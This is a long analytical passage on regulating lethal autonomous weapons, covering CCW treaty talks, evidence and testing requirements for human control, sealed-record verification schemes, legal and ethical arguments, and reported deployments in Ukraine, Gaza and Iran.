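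At most, therefore, the report still implies a requirement for evidence. According to the chair's summary, its measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Supporters of an evidence requirement can fairly argue that it is hard to see how a state could know this about the munition without trials. A state that wants to deploy can reply that it has done whatever trials it considers necessary, and the report does not specify how good the evidence must be.

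### Control over the weapon or over its effects

During the final session, the phrase changed from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the old order might suggest that people must control a weapon continuously while it operates. Human Rights Watch wanted the word "human" attached to both nouns. Another transcript with the same title, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows that the dispute was about substance as well as grammar. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a state may need, while Greece accepted the new order because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

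Some delegations considered wording under which people would keep the capacity to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". The loitering munition would fail that standard whenever the enemy jammed its link. Singapore objected that the wording contradicted the idea of autonomy and that nobody could apply it to air defence, where a person has only seconds to intervene. This is a strong objection to requiring constant control of every weapon, but a weaker one to requiring it of a munition that could circle for another minute while someone looks at the picture.

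The Red Cross did not ask for constant control either. In its view, IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack and be able to anticipate, direct and limit them. A commander could do this before launch by limiting the weapon to a short search over an empty stretch of desert. The state would then need evidence about what commanders know, and the operator's reaction time would matter less.

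The Red Cross and Canada disagreed about the measures meant to provide this control, such as limits on area, duration and types of target. The Red Cross considered all of them necessary for every autonomous weapon, even though the details would vary and the text set no thresholds. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations, so under its reading a state could leave out a measure that did not suit its weapon. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional.

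### Which states want a treaty

The number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft grew from 42 in September 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, 2025) to over 70 by August 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). By the end of the final session it had reached 76, of which 70 were parties to the CCW and so could take part in its decisions. Those 70 are a majority of the 128 parties, but under the consensus rule a single objection can block a decision.

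Austria told the September meeting that it wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, arguing that more discussion would not settle the questions the experts had left open. South Africa also asked for a negotiating mandate. Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument but would accept one that mixed binding and political commitments.

Russia's delegate called human control important for compliance with international humanitarian law, but said each state should decide what form that control takes. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons had big advantages. If every state may choose both the form of control and the evidence for it, two states could deploy the same munition under very different rules and both claim to comply.

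The United States praised the passages on human judgment and asked for more time to work out how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons. It proposed specialised subgroups and voluntary sharing of national practice. China supported the "continuous development of rules" and a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not say whether the result should be binding. Türkiye said the experts' work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument.

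In October, 163 states backed a resolution in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the Red Cross describing it as a call to negotiate an instrument. Support was similar for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which the full Assembly adopted by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. But the 2025 resolution was more modest, and the campaign criticised it for not reflecting the majority's wish to start negotiations. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind the states that vote for them, so voting for one is easier than accepting limits on one's own weapons.

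The CCW's Review Conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference president said the parties had agreed on "develop" instead.

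The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that the experts had not been given an immediate mandate to negotiate one. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse". The parties have at least moved from listing the elements of a possible instrument to writing one, so supporters of an evidence requirement have another chance to include pre-deployment testing.

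### Why inspecting the weapon is not enough

Even with a binding treaty, each state would be unsure whether its rivals were obeying it. Inspectors can count missiles or look for banned chemicals, but they mostly can't tell whether a weapon is under human control by examining it. Two loitering munitions might have the same wings, camera and warhead, but one attacks only after a person approves, while the other attacks unless a person aborts. The difference could be one software setting, which a technician could change after the inspectors left.

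Inspectors could ask to read the software, but states would be reluctant to show it. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the experts' report should require it to share source code or training data. An enemy who obtained the software could use it to find decoys that always fool the weapon. Even with full access, inspectors could not tell how many munitions one operator will supervise, or whether a commander will check for refugees before launch.

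Some facts about the hardware would still be useful. A munition with no antenna cannot receive an abort command after launch, so inspectors could rule out live supervision. An antenna would prove much less, because the operator might never use it. A small fuel tank is better evidence, since a munition with fuel for 40 minutes cannot search for nine hours, whatever its software permits. A treaty that limited range and flying time would be easier to check than one that required adequate human judgment, but it would leave many harms unaddressed, since a munition can hit a bus in its first minute of flight.

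Outside observers of a war face similar limits. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how much humans were involved in a particular attack. Video of a munition diving at a vehicle looks the same whether or not anyone approved the attack.

The chair's summary of the September report mentions no inspections. The transcript of France's statement lists "verification measures" among the report's contents, but this may be a translation of the French *contrôle*, which can mean control or checking. The American proposal for voluntary exchanges would build some confidence, and India suggested that the experts discuss how states carry out the agreed elements. Both would give governments more information about each other's rules than about what happens in an attack. The CCW may also be a poor forum for negotiating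 anything stricter. Anews reported that procedural disputes in November prevented the parties from even reviewing how they implement the existing convention.

### Sealed records of human decisions

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep sealed records of the human decisions behind their attacks, so that investigators could examine the records afterwards. Investigators would check how people had used a weapon, so they would not need to inspect its design to predict how people would use it.

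A seal of this kind can be a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single frame of a video would produce a different string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the video. For a version of the munition that needs approval for each attack, the procedure might run as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, what the operator did and when.
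2. It calculates the hash and sends only that to an international body, which notes the time.
3. The munition later turns out to have hit a bus, and investigators ask the state for the record.
4. They calculate the hash again. If it matches, nobody has altered the record since the state registered it.

The state reveals nothing about its sensors or tactics unless someone investigates. Investigators could also open records at random. If 5% of several thousand records showed no real human decision, opening 59 records would give a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. To detect a rate of 1% with the same confidence, they would need to open 299, the same number as for failure-free trials.

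A hash cannot show that the record was true when it was registered. A state could let the munition attack by itself, film an officer pressing a button ten minutes later, and register the film. A registration deadline of a few seconds would make this harder, but honest armies would also miss it if their link was jammed or broken. The state could also leave its worst attacks unregistered. Investigators who sampled only registered attacks would never find these, so they would need an independent count of attacks from wreckage, satellites or witnesses. If a state refuses to open a record, someone needs the authority to treat the refusal as a violation, and states may find that hard to agree on in a forum that works by consensus.

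An accurate and complete record of human decisions may still show very little control. Investigators who saw 600 approvals at about one second each would have good reason to doubt that anyone was judging the targets. They would learn less from records of the autonomous version of the munition, which attacks unless the operator aborts. If the operator did nothing, the record could look the same whether they had studied the picture and agreed or had been looking at another screen.

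For the autonomous version, it would make more sense to seal the commander's decision before launch, including the box, the time limit and the latest information about civilians. This would work even if the enemy jammed the link a minute later. Investigators could then check whether the commander had relied on a three-day-old map. Registering a hash just before each launch might warn an enemy of an attack, but the army could hide its launches by sending a hash every ten minutes, whether or not it was about to launch.

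Records of attacks come too late for the evidence requirement, since people may already have died. But an army could seal records of its trials in the same way. It could register hashes of its pass mark, its test plan and the munition's software before the first flight, and a hash of every result afterwards. If it later showed the original files to foreign reviewers, they could confirm that it had not lowered the pass mark after poor results or changed any results it had registered. They could also pick a few munitions from a warehouse and check that the software matched the version in the trials, but they would not know whether the army changed it afterwards.

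## Is proof of human control unnecessary if the weapon obeys the law?

Suppose the hypothetical loitering munition attacks only armoured vehicles, stays inside its assigned area and never causes excessive harm to civilians. Some lawyers, philosophers and governments would ask why anyone must also prove that people control it. In their view, control matters only because it helps an army to fight lawfully or kill fewer civilians, so a weapon that did both well could operate with less of it. If they are right, evidence of human control is the wrong evidence to require. But they still have to explain how a state would know, before deployment, that the munition behaves this well.

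### The law regulates attacks

IHL applies to every weapon, and its rules on attacks set no minimum level of human control. Schmitt and Thurnher, two lawyers at the US Naval War College, conclude in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful. Even a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians could be used lawfully, they argue, against a tank formation in remote desert, as long as no civilians were there and something kept the weapon from leaving. They add that autonomous weapons may not be held to a stricter legal standard than weapons that people operate. Fighters disguised as civilians have fooled human soldiers for centuries, and rifles are still not considered indiscriminate weapons.

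The United States has argued along these lines at the CCW for years. Its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) called the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for all weapons. Its *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) stated that control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". It gave the example of an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and hands it back once the danger has passed, so the pilot briefly loses control but the aircraft still does what the pilot wants.

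This is a good argument against treating an abort button as a legal necessity, but a poor one against requiring evidence, and its supporters mostly don't use it to oppose that requirement. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) calls testing and legal review "essential". It says that whether a commander may rely on a machine to identify a target depends on how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, what else the commander knows, and how urgent the decision is. Anderson and Waxman's *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* argues that military lawyers must be able to test each system to learn where its use would be lawful.

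According to Schmitt and Thurnher, an existing rule bars an army from using an autonomous weapon if a weapon under human control would do less harm to civilians, unless the alternative would make the mission less likely to succeed or put its operator at significant risk. To follow that rule, an army needs some idea of how much harm each weapon would do.

Some of the evidence also has to be about people. Schmitt and Thurnher expect the commander to understand the munition's limits and the values programmed into it. They think the decision to use it generally becomes less reasonable the longer it has been since a person last set those values. A state that relied on existing law would therefore have to show that its commanders could foresee the munition's attacks well enough to launch it lawfully, though it would not have to prove a fixed level of control. The Red Cross similarly says that people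 must control a weapon's effects.

*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* points out that one plausible example of a lawful autonomous weapon refutes the claim that all of them must break the law. The weapon in the empty desert may be such an example, but it is no evidence about whether a munition that will search farmland can comply. States also disagree about what existing law requires, and Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time Killer Robots* (2021) treats this disagreement as a reason to clarify the law in a new instrument. Even states that want to stay within IHL may want more detailed rules. In 2025, for example, a group including Australia, Canada, Japan and Poland proposed draft articles based on IHL, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025).

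### Would machines kill fewer civilians?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made a more ambitious argument. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) summarises it as the claim that using autonomous weapons is justified as long as fewer people die than if humans did the fighting. Heyns noted that a machine could hold its fire and would feel no urge for revenge. A machine could even sacrifice itself to find out whether someone is a combatant.

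Human soldiers do not set a very high standard. The F-15 pilots who shot down the two Black Hawks had first flown close enough to look at them, and the crew of the USS Vincennes believed the airliner was diving towards them although their computers correctly showed it climbing. If a machine would have avoided such mistakes, banning it would lead to more deaths. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) goes further, arguing that states must deploy autonomous weapons that match the average performance of human-controlled ones, such as drones, in following the laws of war. One reason it gives is that fewer soldiers would suffer psychological harm from making life-and-death decisions.

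All this depends on how well the machines perform. Simpson and Müller call it a "deep and difficult question" whether autonomous weapons would make civilians safer. Arkin expects they would, while Noel Sharkey, also a roboticist, expects the opposite. A state that deployed the munition to save lives, without first testing whether it does, would be relying on a forecast.

An army could also gain some of the promised benefits while still having a person approve each attack. These include munitions that deactivate themselves, better awareness of civilians and better estimates of an attack's effects, all listed in the United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020). The case for autonomy is stronger for the other benefits on the list, which are faster and more accurate automated targeting and less need to fire immediately in self-defence.

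Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* compares autonomous weapons with human soldiers, instead of asking only whether the weapons can comply with IHL. This is fairer than comparing them with a perfect soldier, but it requires measuring the soldiers' error rate too. If soldiers make 10 wrong attacks in every 1,000 and the weapon makes five, testers would need about 4,700 engagements by each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Ruling out a fixed error rate of 1 in 100 takes only 299 failure-free trials, so comparing weapons with soldiers may require more evidence than setting a fixed limit.

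A lower error rate can also accompany more deaths. If the munition were so cheap that the army made 3,000 attacks with it instead of 1,000 with soldiers, the army would make 15 wrong attacks instead of 10, even though the error rate would fall from 1% to 0.5%.

### Risks that civilians could accept

Simpson and Müller defend autonomous weapons without relying on the total number of deaths. They compare these weapons to bridges. Nobody builds a bridge to survive every possible flood, because the money could do more good elsewhere. Engineers build it to a required level of reliability, which Simpson and Müller call its *tolerance level*. This level depends on the bridge's value, the cost of strengthening it, the harm a collapse would do, and who would suffer that harm. An autonomous weapon would also have a tolerance level, which would include how reliably it must attack only combatants.

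The obvious objection is that when an army sends munitions instead of soldiers, it protects its own side, while civilians on the other side are exposed to the munitions' errors and get nothing in return. Simpson and Müller take this seriously because they accept that fewer deaths do not justify every way of distributing risk. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. Halving everyone's risk would reduce this to 20. Another policy would reduce it to 11, but it would raise the risk for one million people to 1 in 100,000 while making the other 19 million much safer. Many people would find that unfair, even though it saves more lives.

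Simpson and Müller reply that autonomous weapons need not make anyone less safe. They compare the weapons to a policy that removes a risk for half the population and halves it for everyone else, so that everyone benefits, though unequally. Civilians in a war zone already face the risk that human soldiers will kill them by mistake, so they would have reason to prefer a munition that made fewer mistakes.

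Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions that the weapon must meet. It must pose less risk to the other side's civilians than an all-human army would, and that risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. They also hold that public authorities have a duty to regulate how companies design and make these weapons. Their argument permits a weapon that sometimes kills civilians by mistake, but only if its error rate is known.

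It also implies that a good average error rate is not enough. Suppose the munition made half as many wrong attacks as soldiers overall, but usually mistook one model of tractor for an armoured vehicle. People in towns would be safer, but farmers might be in more danger. That would resemble the policy that saved lives by putting a million people at greater risk. To meet Simpson and Müller's standard, testers should report errors separately for the main groups of people who might be nearby. The APA blog's standard of matching average performance would let a state ignore any added danger to farmers.

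### One thousand proposed attacks

The earlier example shows where these views differ. An operator reviews 1,000 proposed attacks and stops half of the 20 wrong ones, but also blocks 5% of the valid ones. With a better munition, only 5 of the 1,000 might be wrong instead of 20.

| Munition | Wrong attacks carried out | Valid attacks carried out | Valid attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% wrong, no operator | 20 | 980 | 0 |
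| 2% wrong, with operator | 10 | 931 | 49 |
| 0.5% wrong, no operator | 5 | 995 | 0 |
| 0.5% wrong, with the same operator | 2.5 | 945 | 50 |

With the first munition, the operator prevents 10 wrong attacks but also 49 valid ones, or about five for each wrong attack. If each wrong attack would have hit a bus and killed eight people, the operator saves 80 people. On a count of lives alone, removing the operator would be better only if the 49 surviving vehicles went on to kill more than 80 people, or about 1.6 each. That is possible if they are shelling a town, but unlikely if they are retreating.

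Simpson and Müller reject the idea that an army may put civilians in more danger to protect its own soldiers. They would compare the munition with an all-human force. If that force would make 15 wrong attacks in the same battle, and every wrong attack were equally dangerous to civilians, the munition would be impermissible without the operator but might be permissible with one.

Existing law is less definite. Under the rule Schmitt and Thurnher describe, the army could try to justify doing without the operator by arguing that losing 5% of its valid attacks would endanger the mission. This might be true of a desperate defence but not of a routine patrol. Supporters of meaningful human control would object that 10 wrong attacks went ahead even with the operator watching, so the operator's presence proves little. Those who want a person to approve every attack would reject the arrangement whatever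 the numbers.

The better munition makes fewer wrong attacks alone than the first one does with an operator, and it loses no valid attacks. Anyone who cares only about results should prefer it. A state that insisted on the first munition because it had a human on the loop would be accepting five extra wrong attacks.

But the better munition may still need an operator. The same operator would prevent two or three more wrong attacks, while blocking about 20 valid ones for each. If supervision counts as part of what is technologically feasible, Simpson and Müller's second condition could still require it. In practice, the operator would probably stop fewer than half of the remaining errors, because they would be rarer and harder to see. At a catch rate of 18%, the operator would prevent about one wrong attack and still block 50 valid ones. That would make the case for an operator much weaker,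 but that conclusion depends on an error rate and a catch rate that somebody has to measure first.

### Judgments without an error rate

The table counts an attack as valid if it hits an armoured vehicle, but whether the attack is proportionate also depends on the state of the war. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of an attack on a command post that would kill five civilians. The attack may bring a large advantage early in a war but much less once the enemy is close to defeat. The post and the number of deaths are the same in both cases, so a test that recorded only the target and the deaths could not show which attack was excessive.

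They answer that a person can make the judgment beforehand. An officer might decide that, in intense fighting, destroying a tank would justify the expected death of one civilian but not of two. The munition would then only have to estimate how many civilians were nearby. If that limit could not be changed, and even one death would be too many in the current situation, the commander would not launch the munition. More advanced weapons might let the commander change the limit during flight.

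This seems a workable answer for short missions. Testers can measure how often the munition counts one civilian when there are three, but no experiment can show whether one was the right limit. A state could still show that its commanders knew the limit, had a sound reason for it and would notice when the situation changed. Reviewers would need to examine those decisions in exercises, so the answer again depends on evidence about people.

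Anderson and Waxman suggest a simpler rule for early weapons. If the munition detected any person within a set distance of the target, it would not fire, or would fire only with approval. That turns most of the problem into one that testers can measure, but it would rule out many attacks. The rule would not protect civilians inside a building where the sensors couldn't detect them.

### Who answers for a wrongful death?

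In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. A court could try a human pilot for this as a war crime, but Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the aircraft's attack. The designers built a machine that learns and acts in ways they cannot predict. The commander did not order the attack and could not have controlled it. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use weapons likely to cause such deaths, because the laws of war require someone to be responsible for those deaths.

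Simpson and Müller, who set out Sparrow's argument before criticising it, compare the aircraft with a child soldier. A child may be too young to take full responsibility for a killing, but the adults who armed the child and sent it to fight are responsible. In the same way, someone is negligent if they give a dangerous task to a machine that isn't competent to do it. The United States' 2018 paper also denies that there is a gap in responsibility, because people remain responsible for their decision to use the weapon.

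This reply works well if the munition was unfit for use, but is less convincing if it was well tested and made a rare mistake. Simpson and Müller admit that nobody may be to blame in that case. They imagine a weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, and think it could be permissible if the required tolerance level allowed for this. They compare it with a drug that is worth selling even though it harms a few patients. The company that sells the drug may owe those patients compensation without having done wrong. A state could likewise owe compensation to the families of people in a misidentified bus, even if no officer deserved punishment.

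Anderson and Waxman think critics care too much about putting individuals on trial. They argue that the law of war protects people mainly by making each side responsible for how it plans and fights, and that it would be a mistake to give up a real reduction in deaths to ensure that a person can always be held accountable. The families of people killed by these weapons might disagree. But human control does not guarantee fair accountability either, because a court could punish an operator who had 12 seconds to decide and was given misleading information.

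Sparrow's critics need at least as much evidence as he does. In Simpson and Müller's scheme, engineers are to blame if they fail to build the weapon to the required standard, commanders if they use it outside its limits, and public authorities if they fail to regulate it. Investigators could not assign blame this way unless someone had set a standard, tested the weapon against it and told the commander the results. Without records of these steps, engineers, commanders and public authorities could each claim to have relied on the others.

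### Lawful killing by a machine

Supporters of the dignity argument hold that a machine wrongs the person it kills because it cannot understand that it is taking a life. This objection would apply even if investigators could always find someone to blame. A weapon's obedience to the law is not enough to answer it because, as Schieman notes, people can follow the law and still act immorally.

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow accepts that the more familiar criticisms leave room for autonomous weapons in limited roles against particular kinds of target. He thinks using them against infantry in cities is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. He then looks to just war theory for a deeper reason why killing by robot seems wrong.

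Anderson and Waxman reply that whether the attacker reliably behaves as it should matters more morally than whether it is a human or a machine. They expect people to become used to trusting machines with their lives as driverless cars and surgical robots prove safer than humans. This comparison only partly supports their argument because, unlike a driverless car, the weapon kills people when it works as intended.

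Their point about gradual change is stronger. Weapons take over human tasks a little at a time, and it is hard to say at which step a killing begins to violate dignity. Defenders of the dignity argument could draw the line where nobody can think about the people in the target and decide to hold fire, but the location of that line again depends on when an attack begins.

### What the state would still have to prove

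Each argument for autonomous weapons removes part of what a state might otherwise have to prove, but the state would still need some evidence before deploying the munition. Even in Schmitt and Thurnher's empty desert, where the munition would not have to tell a bus from a tank, the state would need to know that the desert was empty and that the munition would stay there.

| Argument | No longer necessary to prove | Still necessary to prove |
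|---|---|---|
| Existing law is enough | A fixed level of human control | Commanders can foresee the munition's attacks well enough to use it lawfully |
| Machines kill fewer civilians | An operator can stop wrong attacks | The munition does less harm than the forces it would replace, in the same conditions |
| The error rate is tolerable | Every wrong attack is preventable | The risk to civilians is lower than from an all-human force, and as low as feasible |

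The second and third arguments could make live supervision unnecessary for a munition that was accurate enough without it. People who value human control for its own sake would still have reason to require supervision, because these arguments treat control only as a means to something else. Only the dignity argument makes test results irrelevant, because it rules out attacks on people altogether. It does not apply to a weapon that shoots down unmanned rockets, which would still have to pass its tests.

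## Is it too late or too costly to wait?

Armed forces have used some autonomous weapons for decades, and both sides in Ukraine have tried newer ones in battle. Critics of the evidence requirement therefore argue that it comes too late, and that a state will lose lives by waiting if its enemies do not wait. The strength of this argument depends on which weapons are already in use, because many so-called autonomous weapons attack only targets that a person has picked.

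### Autonomous weapons already in use

| Weapon | What a person decides | What the software does | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx and similar ship defences | When to switch automatic fire on and off | Picks out and shoots at fast incoming objects | Very good; in service since about 1980 |
| Harpy, a radar-hunting munition | Where and when to launch it | Finds a radar and dives at it | Good on the design, poor on particular attacks |
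| Kargu-2 drone, Libya, 2020 | Disputed | Disputed | Poor |
| Drones with last-stage guidance, Ukraine | The target | Steers the drone for the final seconds | Good |
| "Terminator" drones, Ukraine, about 2024 | The area | Attacks whatever it finds there | One drone-maker's account |
| Molniya drones, Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | The site, such as a petrol station | Picks an object at the site | Fairly good, but mostly from one side |

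There is no public record of any state showing, before it used a lethal autonomous weapon, that people could control it. The Phalanx probably comes closest, because the Pentagon's test office has published summaries of ship-defence trials, but these mainly cover whether the weapons hit incoming missiles.

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship from missiles in roughly the last 2 km of their flight. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers that distance in under seven seconds, while the operator of the hypothetical loitering munition needs 11 seconds on average to stop an attack. The crew therefore controls the gun mostly by deciding when to switch on automatic fire. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the USS Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at decoys released by the battleship USS Missouri, and some rounds hit the Missouri.

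The Harpy's users also make their decisions before launch. A radar signal is easier to recognise than a vehicle, but the munition cannot identify who is standing near the antenna. Israel sold Harpies to China in the 1990s, so a major power had offensive autonomous weapons long before the talks in Geneva began.

In 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that forces in Libya had used weapons including the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, against retreating fighters, and that these weapons could attack without a data link. The Kargu-2 is often described as the first machine to hunt people by itself, but the panel did not identify any attack it had made without a data link, or anyone it had killed. The manufacturer has said that an operator must approve each attack. The report is therefore weak evidence that the drone chose a human target, though it is reasonable evidence of what the drone might be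 able to do.

Last-stage guidance is much more common. An operator picks a target on a screen, and software steers the drone the rest of the way, even if jamming breaks the link. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that Ukraine and Russia both use drones that sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack alone. A drone that does only this is closer to a guided missile than to an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because a person selected the target. However, the operator cannot call off the attack once the link is lost.

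Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026) quotes New Scientist's interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone-maker, about a single test of "Terminator" drones two years earlier. Ten drones flew 3 to 5 km towards the front line over about ten minutes, then searched for targets, with no communications link or video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Piloted drones later found a couple of soldiers and a truck, according to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*. The claim that the autonomous drones killed the soldiers is an inference, because no recording shows the attacks and Kokhanovskyy did not oversee the test himself.

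The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 left better evidence. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian experts examined wreckage from this drone and similar ones. They found no antennas, and none of the roughly six drones in the group had transmitted radio signals. An unencrypted minicomputer contained pictures of the terrain and code that showed which kinds of object the drone could recognise. The experts believe an operator sent the drone to a petrol station, where its software was supposed to choose what to hit, probably propane tanks. Most of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are not neutral. Reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed civilians.

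Even if the Ukrainian account is right, these deaths do not clearly show that software chose the wrong target. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before it reached the tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. A person had also apparently chosen the petrol station. La Nación's *Rusia prueba en Ucrania drones con IA* cites Ukrainian air defence officials as saying that Russia's tests targeted civilian objects such as fuel pumps, as well as military recruitment centres. An operator with complete control over the drone could still have sent it to an unlawful target.

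The Ukrainian drone-maker called his country's attack a test, and Ukrainian officials described Russia's flights the same way. The evidence requirement restricts deployment but not testing, so an army could avoid it by calling its first thousand attacks a trial. To prevent this, the requirement would need to treat any attack on a real enemy as deployment.

### Decision-support systems in Gaza and Iran

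Israel and the United States have also used software that proposes targets but cannot attack them. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, and officers reportedly checked mainly that the target was a man. The magazine also reported that the army knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined targets independently.

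If the officers were right, checking all 37,000 people at that speed would have taken one person about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. About 3,700 of the identifications would have been wrong, and checking the target's sex would have caught few of them. The account relies on anonymous witnesses, and the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. But if the account is accurate, the approvals were too fast to add much control. An army that relies on approvals would need to test how many its people can judge properly in an hour.

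Much less is public about how people checked AI output during the 2026 war with Iran, in which US forces used Anthropic's Claude. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV mentions a strike on an elementary school in Minab, beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, that killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. The report does not attribute the strike to AI, and the use of AI tools at the time is not evidence that they caused it. People using bad maps or old intelligence can make such a mistake without AI, as in the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Several targeting experts hope that more automation would help, for example by comparing proposed targets with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review.

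### Jamming and swarms

Jamming is a strong military reason for autonomy, because a remotely piloted drone is nearly useless without its link to the operator. The enemy can also jam satellite navigation. According to International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Russia's V2U drone finds its way by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, which Ukrainian intelligence thinks is probably a response to such jamming.

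But a drone that can navigate by itself doesn't also need to choose its own target. If the operator can see a tank before jamming cuts the link, the drone only has to guide itself the rest of the way. If the target is a bridge or a fuel depot, a commander can choose it from a satellite picture before launch. Jamming requires software to choose the target only when the link fails before anyone has found one, such as when an army is hunting vehicles far behind enemy lines. In those cases, a commander is also likely to know least about who else is nearby, so evidence about the weapon matters more.

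Swarms create a different problem because they can arrive faster than people can approve shots. Suppose 60 attack drones reach a base within two minutes. An operator who needs six seconds to judge and approve each shot could deal with only 20. Three operators might manage if they divided the work perfectly, but the attacker could send 600 drones next time. No amount of training would let people approve each shot, so the base needs automatic fire. People can control it mainly by deciding when to switch it on and what it may shoot at.

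This is a good argument for autonomous defence against drones and missiles. It applies much less to loitering munitions, because a commander chooses when to launch them and they could be programmed to circle for longer before attacking. A swarm of an army's own munitions would also be too large for people to supervise, but the army chooses the size of that swarm.

### Rivals and American plans

Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, told the New York Times that "autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons" and that countries with them would be protected, according to RazomUA. La Nación reports that he also said Ukraine had spent several months testing a fully autonomous system against fuel depots and military equipment in Crimea, without civilian casualties. A country under attack has a reason not to wait while its opponent runs its own tests.

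The comparison with nuclear weapons probably overstates how long a lead would last. The minicomputers in the Russian drones cost a few hundred dollars each. Nvidia, which makes them, told the Times they were consumer products that resellers could supply to Russia. Such cheap parts make it hard to stop a rival from building autonomous weapons. They also make catching up easier for a state that waited, although it would still need its own software, factories and trained crews.

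American planners think competition may push them towards more autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets, but did not publish it. According to Bloomberg, the new version describes a move from having a human in the loop to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

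The doctrine is evidence of what the Pentagon expects, not of what it has deployed. It does not replace the senior reviews that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. If people will monitor attacks instead of starting them, experiments on whether they can stop wrong attacks become much more important.

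The Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, is meant to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent reports that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. Setting up the command requires legislation, but the officials planning it wrote that the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. This suggests they do not intend to let Congress delay them much. But the command would cover uncrewed forces in general, including drones that people fly remotely, so the plan does not show that the United States has decided to let more weapons choose their own targets.

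### Counting the cost of a delay

Waiting can lead to deaths on both sides. Fedorov argues in NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* that robots and drones save soldiers. Remotely piloted drones already do this, so delaying an autonomous weapon would lose only the additional lives it would save.

Suppose the loitering munition would save five soldiers a month. Full trials in the desert take about 20 months, so waiting for them would cost 100 lives. Now suppose the army would make 100 attacks a month with the munition, and that every wrong attack would kill eight people in a bus. Over 20 months, a good munition that made one wrong attack in 1,000 would kill about 16 civilians. A bad one that made one in 20 would kill about 800. If *q* is the probability that the munition is bad, the expected number of civilian deaths from deploying it immediately is

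16(1 − *q*) + 800*q*.

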